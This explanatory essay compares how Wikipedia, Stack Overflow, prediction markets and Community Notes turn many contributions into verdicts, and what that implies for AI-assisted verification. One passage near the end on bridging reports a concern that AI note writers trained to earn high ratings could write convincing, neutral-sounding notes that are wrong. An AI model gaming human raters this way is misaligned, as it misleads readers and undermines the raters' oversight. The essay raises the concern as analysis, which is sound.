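# Why some collaborative knowledge projects survive, and what that implies for AI-assisted verification

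## Four kinds of crowd knowledge project and what survival means

In a crowd knowledge project, many people, most of them not employees of the project, contribute or judge information that others rely on. Wikipedia is the best-known example. Others are Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions; prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the odds serve as a forecast; and Community Notes, where users of the social network X add context to each other's posts. Each project has a verdict rule, a procedure that turns contributors' writing, edits, answers, ratings or trades into one public result, such as the text of an article or a price.

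Some of these projects have lasted for decades, while many similar ones ended early. Their records show how strangers have succeeded and failed at checking claims together, which is more interesting now that AI systems can write claims faster than anyone can check them.

### The four projects

Wikipedia is a free encyclopedia that began in January 2001 as an offshoot of Nupedia, an encyclopedia written and reviewed by experts. *Wikipedia at 25* (Seets, Lieb and Smith, 2026) reports that Wikipedia held over 66 million articles by December 2025. More than 600,000 account holders had edited at least once in the previous 30 days, a little under half of them on the English edition. Wikipedia-approved bots make nearly 40% of the edits, doing chores such as fixing links and countering vandalism. The human editors are largely volunteers, and DW cites an estimate that only 10–20% of them are women.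 The History of the Web traces the project's ethos to the free software movement, whose members also gave their work away. Volunteers also wrote most of the rules, adding to a few founding ones such as neutrality. The Wikimedia Foundation, a nonprofit, hosts the site and relies on donations.

Stack Overflow produces a public archive of programming questions, with answers that readers vote up or down. Jeff Atwood and Joel Spolsky founded it in 2008 as a business, and the investment group Prosus now owns it. The programmers who answer get no pay. They do get reputation points: originally ten for each vote in favour of an answer, as Spolsky recalled in Joel on Software's *A Dusting of Gamification* (2018), where he also stressed that a vote lets people know their effort helped someone. Points may matter less than they seem to. In a survey in *The Phantom Steering Effect in Q&A Websites* (2020),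 87.1% of respondents said they took part to increase their own knowledge and 68.6% to contribute to the community. Half wanted a higher reputation score, and 24.2% wanted the site's badges. (The respondents had clicked on an advertisement and received $10 each, so they may not be typical, and people tend to report their nobler motives.)

A prediction market produces a probability. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum, say $1, if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. A price of 63 cents amounts to a forecast of roughly 63%. A trader who thinks the true chance is 75% expects to gain 12 cents on each contract, and her buying pushes the price toward her estimate. People take part mainly because they can profit from what they know. On markets that use play money, they compete for standing instead. Companies such as Kalshi and Polymarket run large real-money markets,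 and the University of Iowa opened a small one for research in 1988. Every market needs a resolution, the decision on what happened, to settle the bets.

Community Notes publishes short notes beneath posts on X. It started in January 2021 as Birdwatch, when X was still Twitter. To join, people need at least six months of activity on X, a verified phone number and a clean record (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025, *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*). Newcomers begin by rating whether other people's notes are helpful, and earn the right to write their own. A note becomes a "helpful note", visible to everyone, only if people who usually disagree rate it well, a principle known as bridging. According to Indicator's *Community fact-checking on X survived Elon Musk. It may not survive AI*, almost 1.3 million people had enrolled by 2025 and more than 280,000 had written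 at least one note, but roughly 90% of notes never reached the public.

Their motives for volunteering are less clear. The heavy users who spoke to Indicator mostly wanted to make the internet slightly better, though the same article cites research in which contributors seemed keen to correct their political rivals. In *The Making of Community Notes*, a 2024 interview with the system's builders, Baxter, Coleman and colleagues said that contributors work anonymously because early participants did not want their names on a note beneath a president's post. They also said that they had never changed the status of an individual note and had no button for doing so. If something goes wrong, they take the whole system down. The team now belongs to SpaceXAI, the company behind X. Since September 2025 it has admitted AI writers, automated accounts that draft notes for human raters to judge. Meta, TikTok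 and YouTube have adopted similar systems.

### Four meanings of success

A crowd knowledge project survives only in a minimal sense if all it does is stay online. People who call such a project a success may mean that newcomers replace the contributors who leave, that its output is accurate, that other people use the output, or that the project resists capture. Capture is lasting control of a project's rules or verdicts by a small group that serves its own ends.

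Accuracy is easiest to measure in prediction markets, where forecasts can eventually be checked against events. For an encyclopedia or a note, someone has to judge accuracy, and the result depends on what they examine. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites an outside review of notes on COVID-19 and vaccines in which 97% were entirely accurate. A system that publishes about one note in ten can reach that figure while leaving many false posts without a note, so errors of omission need a separate count.

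Use has become harder to measure because readers can now benefit from a site without visiting it. Seets and colleagues counted about 508 million human views of Wikipedia articles a day over the past decade. In 2025, crawlers and other automated visitors added more than 88 billion views, while the Wikimedia Foundation reported that human views had fallen by roughly 8%. Developers train language models on Wikipedia, so some of the people who stopped visiting presumably still read its contents through those models.

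Capture is easy to confuse with concentration. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible Community Notes, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*. Writing was extremely concentrated, but human raters still decided which notes appeared. A small bloc of raters who reliably kept notes about their favourite politician from appearing would be much closer to capture, even if they wrote no notes themselves.

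A project can succeed in one of these four ways while failing in another, and Stack Overflow is the clearest case. Its users posted 207,169 questions in March 2014 and 969 in September 2026, according to Cornelißen's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026). By the standard of keeping contributors, that is close to total failure. Yet the site's answers are still in use. In a reply quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), the company's head of community pointed out that developers of AI models train on them and that programmers visit the site to verify AI output. The business has done well too. Techzine quotes a 2025 report in which Prosus credited Stack Overflow with most of the 12% revenue growth at two of its education companies. The company has an obvious interest in this account, but nothing in it is implausible. Use can stay high for some time after contributors leave,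 because today's users rely on answers written years ago. But as Cornelißen notes, hardly anyone is writing such answers for new programming tools.

### Cheap claims, scarce attention

All of these projects need people willing to check claims, and such people were scarce well before language models. Augenstein, Bakker and colleagues (2025) count 439 independent professional fact-checking projects worldwide as of May 2024 in *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media*, too few to cover the volume of posts. Crowds were supposed to fill the gap, but they have too few raters as well. A proposed Community Note needs about ten ratings before it can be classed as helpful. Miller and colleagues found that 54% of the notes still without a verdict in June 2026 had fewer than ten.

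AI has sped up writing much more than checking. A model can draft a note, a programming answer or an encyclopedia paragraph in seconds, but a person who checks the draft properly still has to open the sources or run the code, which takes about as long as before. X allows its most successful AI writers up to 500 notes a day each. If each note needs ten ratings, a single account writing at that limit requires 5,000 human ratings a day. Polished writing also used to be a rough sign that somebody had taken care over a text, so checkers could use it to decide what to examine more closely, but it is no longer a reliable guide.

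The obvious response is to use AI for the checking too. In AI-assisted verification, AI helps people decide whether a claim is correct, but people still do some of the judging. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes a wide range of human involvement. In some proposals, people write the notes and a model only summarises them. In the system the paper examines, a model writes the draft, and people rate it and suggest revisions. Mohammadi and colleagues report that other researchers have gone further and simulated the crowd with AI agents. This no longer counts as AI-assisted verification, because no person is judging anything.

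The related term in AI safety research is scalable oversight, which covers methods that let people judge AI work too plentiful or too difficult for them to check unaided. Developers train models partly on human ratings of their answers, and the concern is that raters who cannot tell a correct answer from a convincing one will reward the convincing one. Researchers have proposed having a second model criticise the first, having two models argue opposite sides before a human judge, and splitting a task into pieces small enough for a person to check.

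Crowd projects offer far more lessons about checking a large volume of material than about checking difficult material. More raters can get through more notes, but adding raters doesn't help much when none of them can follow the argument. Augenstein and colleagues make a similar point about health, science and economics, where most note writers probably lack the expertise to verify a complex claim and tend to rely on analyses that professionals have already published.

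### What a few famous survivors can teach

Failed projects had many of the same features as Wikipedia, so listing Wikipedia's features is not enough to show what other projects should copy. Hill, in *Essays on volunteer mobilization in peer production* (2013), observes that the vast majority of attempts at this kind of volunteer collaboration never attract even a second contributor. Few people write about these failures. Lessons drawn only from the projects that lasted suffer from survivorship bias, because they credit success to traits that may have been just as common among the failures.

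Suppose that 1,000 projects start and that 900 of them are open, meaning anyone can edit. Ten projects survive, nine of them open. Open and closed projects then have the same survival rate, one in a hundred, so openness made no difference. An observer who saw only the ten survivors could not have known this, and might have thought openness was decisive because nine of the ten were open.

Studying failures helps, which is why Hill interviewed the founders of seven online encyclopedia projects that started before Wikipedia. But there are still few cases to compare, and the four systems described above differ in many ways. Prediction markets can pay their contributors, and the others generally do not. Wikipedia belongs to a nonprofit and had to find its own readers, while Community Notes appears inside a social network that already had an enormous audience. With four cases and at least as many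 differences between them, almost any of those differences could explain the outcome.

Other kinds of evidence fill some of these gaps, but each has its own weakness. A formal model or simulation can show that a verdict rule will fail if people behave in a certain way, but not whether they do. Mohammadi and colleagues describe a test on more than 15,000 simulated datasets in which a small fraction of bad raters was enough to keep helpful Community Notes from being published. Finding out whether X has such raters, and how many, requires the real rating records. Interviews and policy documents are good evidence of what people intended, but much weaker evidence of what happened as a result.

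Activity counts cover everyone and do not depend on anybody's memory, but they do not explain why activity rose or fell, and they can change later. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) took its number from Stack Overflow's public database, but by late October the same database gave 1,175 for that month. The database leaves out deleted questions, so its counts for past months keep changing. Records from a working system reflect real users and real stakes, but the operator is often the one who analyses them. Miller and colleagues, for example, are measuring their own product, though X publishes the notes, ratings and scoring code, so outsiders can repeat much of the work.

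Causes are easier to identify in a natural experiment, where an outside event changes conditions for some groups but not others. A sharp cut-off in the rules can allow a similar comparison. The research that Indicator describes compared people whose first Community Note scored just above the threshold for publication with people whose first note scored just below it. The two groups should be nearly alike in ability and enthusiasm, so a later difference between them probably comes from publication. People whose first note was published were 5% more likely to write another. The effect is modest, but it is better evidence about motivation than founders' recollections.

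Controlled experiments, in which researchers randomly assign participants to conditions, provide even stronger evidence about cause but usually weaker evidence about anything that takes time to develop. Participants tend to be paid to work for about an hour on claims that someone else chose. Such an experiment can show whether people judge claims better with AI help, but not whether they would still volunteer to do it five years later.

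## How each system turns many contributions into one verdict

The oldest evidence on when to trust a crowd comes from formal models. In the best-known one, from 1785, the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet worked out how a jury's reliability depends on its size. People still cite his theorem as the main reason to believe in the wisdom of crowds. But the theorem assumes that jurors err independently, which is rarely true of real crowds and may be even less true of groups of AI models.

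### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet's jury theorem applies to a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. It assumes that every judge has the same chance of picking the correct answer, that this chance is above one half, and that whether one judge is right is independent of whether another is. Under these assumptions, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and its chance of being right approaches 100%.

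If 11 judges are each independently right 60% of the time, the majority is right when at least six of them are. The chance that exactly k judges are right is C(11, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(11−k), where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges from 11. Adding this up for k from 6 to 11 gives about 75%. With 101 judges, each still right 60% of the time, the figure is about 98%.

Majority voting improves accuracy on questions that judges usually get right, but reduces it on questions they usually get wrong. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority verdict of 11 judges is right about 25% of the time, and a larger jury does worse still.

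### Shared errors

Keeping judges apart does not make their errors independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists influences that separated judges can still share, such as witness reports, concepts and methods, or heat and noise. A convincing liar on the witness stand can mislead most of a jury. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), who call the independence premise "notoriously violated", proved a more modest replacement for Condorcet's theorem, in which large crowds do better than small groups but are still fallible.

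Statisticians measure the problem with the correlation between judges' errors, written ρ. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if all the judges always err together. *SLMJury* (2026), a paper on small language models as judges, gives the usual formula for n judges who each err with probability ε. The variance of their average vote is ε(1 − ε)/n × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]. For independent judges the bracket equals 1, so dividing n by the bracket gives the number of independent judges whose average would be just as noisy:

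effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

A hundred judges with a correlation of 0.1 count as about 9 independent judges (100/10.9). Adding another thousand would barely help, because the effective number cannot exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which here is 10.

The effect of correlated errors may be hard to see in a small panel. Suppose judges are right 60% of the time overall, but 70% of the time on four questions in five and only 20% of the time on the remaining fifth, where the evidence is misleading. A majority of 11 such judges is right about 74% of the time, almost the same as if their errors were independent. A majority of several thousand is right about 80% of the time, and adding more judges doesn't raise that figure, because a crowd that large already gets nearly every ordinary question right and nearly every misleading one wrong. It would need different evidence to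 do better.

Researchers have measured these correlations in AI models, which can judge each other's work. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten AI judges had an average error correlation of 0.206 and so counted as only 3.51 independent judges, even when all ten agreed. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges counted as about 2.2 votes, and adding judges beyond the fifth had almost no benefit. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that answered a question wrongly picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. The models' majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but there was no way to know in advance which one.

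Accounts that all run on one model should share even more errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* compared two versions of a model that differed only in the random seed used in training, and found error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, against an average of 0.24 between different models. Ten judges with a correlation in that range would provide little more evidence than two independent judges. If fifty accounts use the same model and all approve a claim, the display may show fifty approvals, but a reader learns little more from them than from the first.

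On Community Notes, AI accounts may write notes but not rate them. X's team and several academic researchers argued for this division of labour before it took effect (Li, De and colleagues, 2025, *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*). It limits the harm from shared errors because human raters can still reject all the notes if ten accounts running on the same model make the same mistake.

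### Edits and talk pages on Wikipedia

On most Wikipedia articles, an editor's change is public immediately. Other editors follow the page through a watchlist and can keep the change, improve it or revert to the earlier version. After a revert, the two sides are supposed to discuss the matter on the article's talk page. Officially, editors do not vote on what an article should say. An editor who reverts the same page more than three times in 24 hours normally receives a temporary block.

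Editors in the discussion try to reach consensus, which Wikipedia's policies define by the strength of the arguments, not the number of people on each side. If the editors involved cannot agree, they can invite others to comment, and someone who took no part may then judge where the consensus lies. Most sentences are never discussed, and unchallenged text stays on the presumption that people who saw it accepted it. The verdict is therefore always provisional, and for an obscure article it may reflect one person's opinion.

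Sourcing rules determine which arguments count. Readers must be able to check material against a reliable published source, and the editor who wants to include the material must provide that source. Editors may not add their own research or conclusions. An editor who is sure that a published figure is wrong must find another source that corrects it.

These rules replace a hard question with an easier one. Few volunteers can judge whether a drug works, but many can judge whether a medical review concluded that it does. In Condorcet's terms, editors might do worse than a coin toss on the first kind of question but usually do better on the second. The rules also introduce a different kind of shared error, because if the reliable sources are wrong, all the careful editors will be wrong too.

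The system assumes that enough people who care about accuracy will notice a bad edit and have the patience to argue about it. The effort required varies widely. Undoing obvious vandalism takes one click, which is less work than the vandalism took. A plausible false sentence that cites a real but irrelevant book takes a minute to write and perhaps an afternoon in a library to refute. Talk-page disputes can take far longer.

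Consensus forms among the people who take part, so the natural attack is to wear the other side down. A small group with plenty of free time can outlast better-informed editors who have less of it. One person can also run several accounts to create the appearance of agreement. Extra accounts are less useful than in a formal vote, because one good argument should still outweigh ten weak ones, but whoever judges the discussion will probably notice how many people seem to be on each side. Administrators can block accounts and restrict who may edit a page, which helps against outsiders but not against a group that has come to include the administrators.

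### Votes and closures on Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow users post competing answers to a question rather than editing a single shared text, and the site ranks the answers by votes. The person who asked can also mark one as accepted, usually because it solved the problem. Until 2021, the accepted answer appeared at the top of the page regardless of its score. Now the highest-scoring answer usually appears first.

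Reputation points determine what each user can do. For most of the site's history, users have needed 15 points to vote up, 125 to vote down and 3,000 to vote to close a question. Three votes close a question, for instance because it duplicates an older one or is too vague, and nobody can then post a new answer unless users vote to reopen it. The group that can decide whether a question stays open is therefore much smaller than the group that can vote on which answer is best.

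The voting rule relies on voters being able to tell a correct answer from one that only looks correct. This is more reasonable for programming than for most subjects, since a reader can run the code and see whether it works. But the votes are far from independent, because everybody can see the current score and people tend to read and reward the answers already near the top. An early answer can also collect votes before anybody has written a better one. Old votes remain after the facts change, so an answer that was right for a 2012 version of a programming language may stay near the top long after the language has changed.

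Voting on answers takes little attention, because most voters came to read the page anyway. Closing questions takes more, because several experienced users have to read a question they have no use for and decide whether it meets the site's standards, then do the same for thousands of others.

A group that votes for its own members' answers can push them up the page. The site's software looks for suspicious patterns, such as one account repeatedly voting for another, and reverses those votes. Without such checks the attack would compound, because the reputation gained from those votes also brings moderation powers. Closing questions can go wrong even when nobody cheats, because the few people with enough points to do it may share a narrow idea of a good question and gradually impose it on everyone else.

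### Market prices and resolution

A vote counts the same whether the voter is an expert or knows nothing. In a prediction market, traders decide how much to stake, and people who know nothing have a good reason to stay out, because a trader profits on average only if she knows something the price does not yet reflect. If she just copies the crowd's estimate of 63% and pays 63 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the event happens, her expected profit is zero. On Stack Overflow, by contrast, a user can add a vote to the leading answer without risking anything.

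Suppose a contract on a merger trades at 50 cents. One trader has learned that the regulator is unlikely to object, and buys until the price reaches 60. Another knows the buyer is short of cash, and sells until it falls to 55. Neither has told anyone what they know, yet the final price reflects both pieces of information. Over time, money moves from traders who are usually wrong to those who are usually right, and influence over prices moves with it.

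In a prediction market, one trader's gain is another's loss, so traders have reason to be wary of each other's offers. Someone offering to sell at 60 cents may know something the buyer doesn't. Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved in 1982 that, under certain conditions, perfectly rational traders whose only motive is private information will not trade with each other. Trading still happens in real markets because some people trade for entertainment, out of loyalty to a candidate, or to insure themselves against a bad outcome.

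A sponsor can also pay for the information directly. The economist Robin Hanson designed an automated trader that always offers to buy and sell, at prices that depend on the bets so far. On a yes-or-no question that opens at 50%, the sponsor can lose at most b × ln 2, where b is an amount the sponsor chooses. If b is $100, the limit is about $69, and a trader who correctly believes the probability is 75% and moves the price there from 50% can expect to make about $13.

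A would-be manipulator can unintentionally subsidize informed traders, as the sponsor does. For example, a campaign that wants to look like a winner might buy contracts on an event with a true chance of 60% until the price reaches 80 cents. Anyone who knows the true chance can then sell contracts worth 60 cents for 80 cents and expect to make 20 cents on each, at the campaign's expense.

Hanson and Ryan Oprea turned this intuition into a formal argument in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (2009). They took a standard model of trading and added a manipulator who wants the price near a target of his own. Other traders know he may be there but are unsure of his target. They allow for the push they expect on average, so that part has no effect on the price. The part they cannot predict works like the trades of a careless gambler, making it more profitable to know the truth.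 More traders then choose to become informed, which can raise average accuracy.

The argument holds only if the information is obtainable and the people who obtain it have enough money and tolerance for risk to trade against the manipulator. In a small market with one very rich manipulator, they may not. Even if prices become more accurate on average, the price can still be badly wrong on the one afternoon when a newspaper quotes it. Theory can't establish how quickly real prices recover, so that has to be measured from trading records.

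Markets may need the attention of only a handful of well-informed traders, but they tie up money. Someone who is certain of an event and pays 95 cents for a contract worth $1 if it happens makes a little over 5%. That is a good return over a week but a poor one over three years, so prices on distant events can stay below $1 even when no serious doubt remains. Someone also has to write the terms of every contract carefully enough to cover unexpected cases.

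The market pays traders according to how a contract is resolved, which may differ from what happened. If a contract depends on whether a government has "fallen" and the prime minister resigns but stays on as caretaker, the price becomes a forecast of how the person resolving it will interpret that word. Manipulators have more reason to target the resolution than the price, because manipulating the price leaves them holding overpriced contracts, while influencing the resolution makes their contracts pay out. They also have reason to bring about the event itself, if they can.

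### Bridging on Community Notes

Community Notes began with a simple vote in which a note needed 84% of its ratings to be favourable. Baxter and colleagues explained that they wanted a rule that resists manipulation, and that a system with open code and data cannot simply add up the votes. They tried several alternatives, including variants of PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages by the links between them, before settling on bridging in February 2022.

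Bridging starts from a table with a row for each rater and a column for each note. Most cells are empty. A filled cell contains 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" or 0 for "not helpful". The software then looks for numbers that reproduce the filled cells as closely as possible through one formula:

predicted rating = μ + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

The first term, μ, is a constant for the general tendency of all raters to call notes helpful. The rater intercept is higher for people who rate all notes generously. The two factors represent the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product raises the predicted rating if they have the same sign and lowers it if their signs differ. The note intercept measures the appeal that remains after accounting for generosity and viewpoint, and it determines whether the note appears.

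The software infers the factors from the ratings alone, without being given anyone's political leaning. It does this by reducing the squared differences between predicted and actual ratings, with a penalty on large values to limit how much a few ratings can shift the estimates. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) uses settings copied from X's public code, in which the penalty on intercepts is five times that on factors (0.15 against 0.03). So where viewpoint can explain a note's popularity, the model attributes the popularity to viewpoint, and the note's intercept stays low.

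A small example shows the effect. Ten people rate four notes. Nine of them belong to a blue camp and one to a green camp, and their ratings fit the formula exactly if μ is 0.5, all rater intercepts are 0, each blue rater has a factor of −1 and the green rater has a factor of +1. (The example ignores the penalties, which would shrink the numbers slightly.)

| Note | Nine blue raters | One green rater | Share "helpful" | Note factor | Note intercept |
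|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Helpful | Not helpful | 90% | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | Helpful | Helpful | 100% | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | Not helpful | Helpful | 10% | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | Not helpful | Not helpful | 0% | 0 | −0.5 |

For Note 1, the predicted rating is 0.5 + 0 + 0 + (−1 × −0.5) = 1 from a blue rater and 0.5 + 0 + 0 + (1 × −0.5) = 0 from the green rater. Viewpoint fully explains these ratings, so the intercept stays at 0. For Note 2, viewpoint doesn't help explain the ratings, so the intercept has to account for them.

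X shows a note if its intercept is at least 0.40, according to *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) and *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026). Note 2 meets this threshold, but Note 1 falls short even though it would easily have passed the old 84% rule. Bertani and colleagues class a note as "not helpful" if its intercept is −0.08 or below, as Note 4's is. Notes 1 and 3 fall between the two thresholds and have no verdict.

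Bertani and colleagues applied both rules to notes from 2021 and 2022 and found that bridging left a larger share undecided. Whether bridging chose better notes is less clear. They asked ten evaluators to judge 160 notes, half from before the change and half from after. The later notes scored higher on average (28.8 against 15.5), but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

### The working system

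The formula is only the core of X's system. The Community Notes documentation of March 2025 describes several versions of the model. A Core model covers places where the programme is well established, an Expansion model adds newer ones, and Topic models handle particular subjects. Andreou and Sirivianos also list models for particular groups of raters. They report a further requirement that a note's own factor lie between −0.5 and 0.5, which prevents a strongly one-sided note from appearing, however popular it is.

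After a note passes, Community Notes holds it for at least 30 minutes to collect more ratings, according to the same documentation. A separate model predicts whether the note would soon lose its status and can extend the wait by up to 180 minutes. In March 2025 the team added the "burstiness" of ratings to this model's inputs, presumably because a sudden rush of ratings can be a sign of coordination. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) describe how the software keeps rescoring notes after publication as ratings arrive, so a note can lose its helpful status and regain it.

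X gives more weight to raters with a record of recognising which notes will appeal across viewpoints. A rating counts towards that record only if the rater gave it before the note received its first verdict, according to Community Notes' *Contributor scores*. This prevents people from building a reputation by agreeing with results that are already public, which is easy to do on Stack Overflow. But it also gives newcomers a reason to guess what others will think. Bertani and colleagues also suspect that newcomers favour "not helpful" ratings, because finding one obvious flaw takes less work than checking that every source supports the note.

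### What bridging assumes

In Condorcet's terms, bridging is a way to find judges whose errors are less correlated. Two people with the same politics probably read the same news and make the same mistakes, so the second one's approval adds little. If two people who usually disagree both approve a note, they are less likely to have been misled in the same way. Baxter and colleagues similarly argue that opponents tend to agree only on notes that are also very accurate.

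That argument works best for errors that follow political lines. Bridging does nothing to counter a mistaken belief about nutrition that is equally common on both sides. It also keeps an accurate note from appearing if one camp refuses to accept it. Baxter and colleagues defend this result by arguing that a correct note which half the audience considers unfair may inform nobody and may damage trust in other notes. This is a reasonable aim for a social network, but the system measures broad acceptance, and accuracy only indirectly. The absence of a note is therefore weak evidence of whether a post is true.

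Every version of the model also places viewpoints on a single line. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the basic model to 212.9 million ratings and found that two lines predict ratings better than one. One line corresponds to left and right. They interpret the other as trust in institutions such as health agencies and established news outlets. If two raters share their politics but differ sharply in that trust, a note they both like has bridged a real disagreement, but the current model does not count that in the note's favor.

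They also looked at notes with at least 100 ratings that hardly divided people politically. X had published 71.5% of those that were neutral on the second line, but only 11.7% of those furthest from neutral on it. This does not prove that X was wrong to hold the others back, because a note that only people who trust institutions find helpful has failed to bridge a divide, and the two-line model gave these notes equally low intercepts. The better-supported conclusion is that choosing the lines means deciding which disagreements count, and that X currently counts only one.

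Bridging takes a lot of raters' attention because every note needs raters from both camps, and extra ratings from one camp don't help until someone from the other camp rates the note. This is already a problem in small language communities. X published 7.76% of Greek notes, compared with 10.85% of notes worldwide. When Andreou and Sirivianos compared notes with equal numbers of ratings, the Greek figure rose to 11.68%. Greek notes were held back by a shortage of raters, not by the bridging rule. Li and colleagues warned that AI writers could overload raters everywhere, and X limits each writer's daily output partly for this reason. Meta's *Community Notes* tries to get more from each judgment by asking raters whether a note would also suit identical or nearly identical posts.

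Attackers can also exploit the scarcity of cross-camp ratings. In the example above, the green rater can block Note 2 by himself. If he rates it "not helpful", its ratings match those of Note 1, and its intercept falls from 0.5 to about 0. A single rater on X has much less power, but a coordinated group can have the same effect, and blocking a note is easier than getting one published. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes one organised attempt, in which a Telegram channel asked its followers to rate down a note that later lost its helpful status. To get a note published, attackers would need accounts that the model places in both camps, which takes a long and convincing history of ratings.

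Another attack needs no false accounts. Li and colleagues point out that AI writers trained to earn high ratings could become very good at writing notes that sound neutral, cite plenty of evidence and are wrong. Such a note passes if it persuades both camps, and every honest rater who finds it convincing raises its score.

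## What project histories show about Wikipedia and its rivals

A rule for reaching verdicts is useless until people contribute. In *Almost Wikipedia*, Hill (2013) tried to explain why Wikipedia attracted millions of contributors when none of the seven earlier online encyclopedias in English attracted nearly as many.

### Eight early encyclopedias

Nieman Lab's *The contribution conundrum* (2011) lists the seven: Interpedia (1993–94), the Distributed Encyclopedia (1997–98), Everything2 (from 1998), h2g2 (from 1999), The Info Network (2000–03), Nupedia (2000–03) and GNUpedia (from 2001, later merged into Nupedia). Several seemed more likely to succeed than Wikipedia. Robert Fernandez, a Wikipedia editor who earlier helped run Everything2, points out that Interpedia could draw on the existing users of Usenet, a network of discussion groups. The BBC backed h2g2, and Everything2 had money and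 a steady supply of visitors from the technology site Slashdot.

Hill recorded 11 interviews, mainly with the projects' founders, each lasting from half an hour to three hours. He also went through about 3,000 pages of archived text. He arrived at three propositions about what had attracted contributors to Wikipedia.

The first is that Wikipedia was a familiar product. Most people who could write an encyclopedia entry had read hundreds of them, so they knew what to do. Other founders wanted to invent a new kind of reference work, and their contributors had to work out what belonged in it. Everything2 took almost any writing on any subject. Fernandez thinks it could have rivaled Wikipedia but became "a third-rate literary magazine", and remembers that one of its longest quarrels was over a poem about a McDonald's dessert.

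Wikipedia was also easy to contribute to. A reader could correct a spelling mistake without logging in and never come back, so even very small contributions were worth making, and they added up.

Hill's third proposition is that nobody seemed to own Wikipedia's text. Wikipedia records who wrote every word, but only on a history page that few readers open. Everything2 put the author's name at the top of each piece and let other users award the piece points. Hill argues that people are more willing to rewrite an article that doesn't seem to belong to someone else. They may also be less nervous about adding a mediocre sentence when their name isn't above it.

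According to Fernandez, none of the seven rivals met more than two of these conditions. Hill concluded that Wikipedia combined an old-fashioned product with a new way of making it.

The third proposition can't be a general law, because Stack Overflow displays a name and a score beside every answer and still attracted millions of contributors. This may be because its users mostly write separate answers. Ownership matters more when people have to change each other's sentences. Familiarity is also hard to separate from usefulness. Encyclopedias have short, neutral entries because readers find them convenient, so a project that dropped the format may have lost contributors because it was making something less useful, even if they understood the project well.

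People usually credit Wikipedia's success to luck, timing or superior technology. According to Fernandez, Hill objected that they have little data to support this, and he also presented evidence against timing and technology. Technology looks like the weakest explanation, since Nieman Lab reports that Wikipedia was the only one of the eight projects that didn't build its own software, and that other founders thought it technically unsophisticated. Timing alone can't explain Wikipedia's success either, because The Info Network, Nupedia and GNUpedia all started within about a year of it.

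In a 2011 talk, Hill offered a fourth proposition, that Wikipedia succeeded by putting content before technology. GNUpedia had several people working on its infrastructure and nobody dedicated to writing articles. Another founder told him that "content was the community's job. But there was no community." Notes on a later talk, *Wikimania 2012* (2018), mention a project with 200 people, three competing versions of its software and only test content. By 2013 Hill had dropped the proposition. The same facts still count against the theory that better technology won, and he may eventually have used them that way.

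This evidence comes partly from founders' memories a decade or more later, when they knew which project had won. Founders may find it easier to say that their idea was too original than to admit that they neglected to recruit contributors. The archives are a useful check because people wrote them before the outcome was clear. A more basic problem is that Hill derived the propositions from these eight projects, so the same eight can't also be used as a test. Hill (2011), in *Almost Wikipedia*, described the method as inductive when announcing the talk. Skomorokh (2011), in *Why Wikipedia survives while others haven't*, mentions a plan to test the propositions on a large dataset. The other two essays in Hill's thesis use large datasets, but to study different questions.

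### Nupedia and Wikipedia's first year

Nupedia is the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because the same people started both projects: Jimmy Wales, whose company paid for Nupedia, and Larry Sanger, whom he hired to run it. Each Nupedia article had to pass through seven stages:

1. An editor assigned the topic to a suitably qualified author.
2. The editor found a lead reviewer who knew the subject.
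3. The lead reviewer and the author revised the draft until the reviewer was satisfied.
4. Other members reviewed it.
5. Copyeditors corrected it.
6. Members could comment on the copyedited version.
7. The editor gave final approval, and the article was formatted for publication.

Each stage was sensible on its own, but an article could stall at any of them, usually because everyone was waiting for one busy volunteer. The process also frightened people. Wales later recalled that when he started an article on the economist Robert Merton, the prospect of review by finance professors was so intimidating that he felt he was back at university. If the encyclopedia's funder felt that way, other potential contributors probably did too.

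*Wikipedia and the End of Open Collaboration?* (Hill and Shaw, 2020) reports that Nupedia had produced no more than about two dozen articles when it folded. Wales and Sanger set up Wikipedia as a side project to supply Nupedia with drafts. Sanger invited Nupedia's mailing list subscribers to try adding a short article, which he said would take five or ten minutes. A January 2002 press release, listed on Sanger's website, announced 20,000 articles in Wikipedia's first year. On average, Wikipedia added about 55 articles a day, more than twice the number Nupedia produced in its lifetime.

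The two totals measure different things. A Nupedia article was long and several people had checked it, while many early Wikipedia articles were only a few sentences. But editors could improve a poor wiki article, while an unfinished Nupedia draft was no use to readers. Nupedia checked articles before publication, so the supply of reviewers limited its output. Wikipedia checked them afterwards, if at all, so it could add articles faster than it could check them. That approach would have been wrong for a medical handbook, but errors did little harm on an obscure website that few people relied on.

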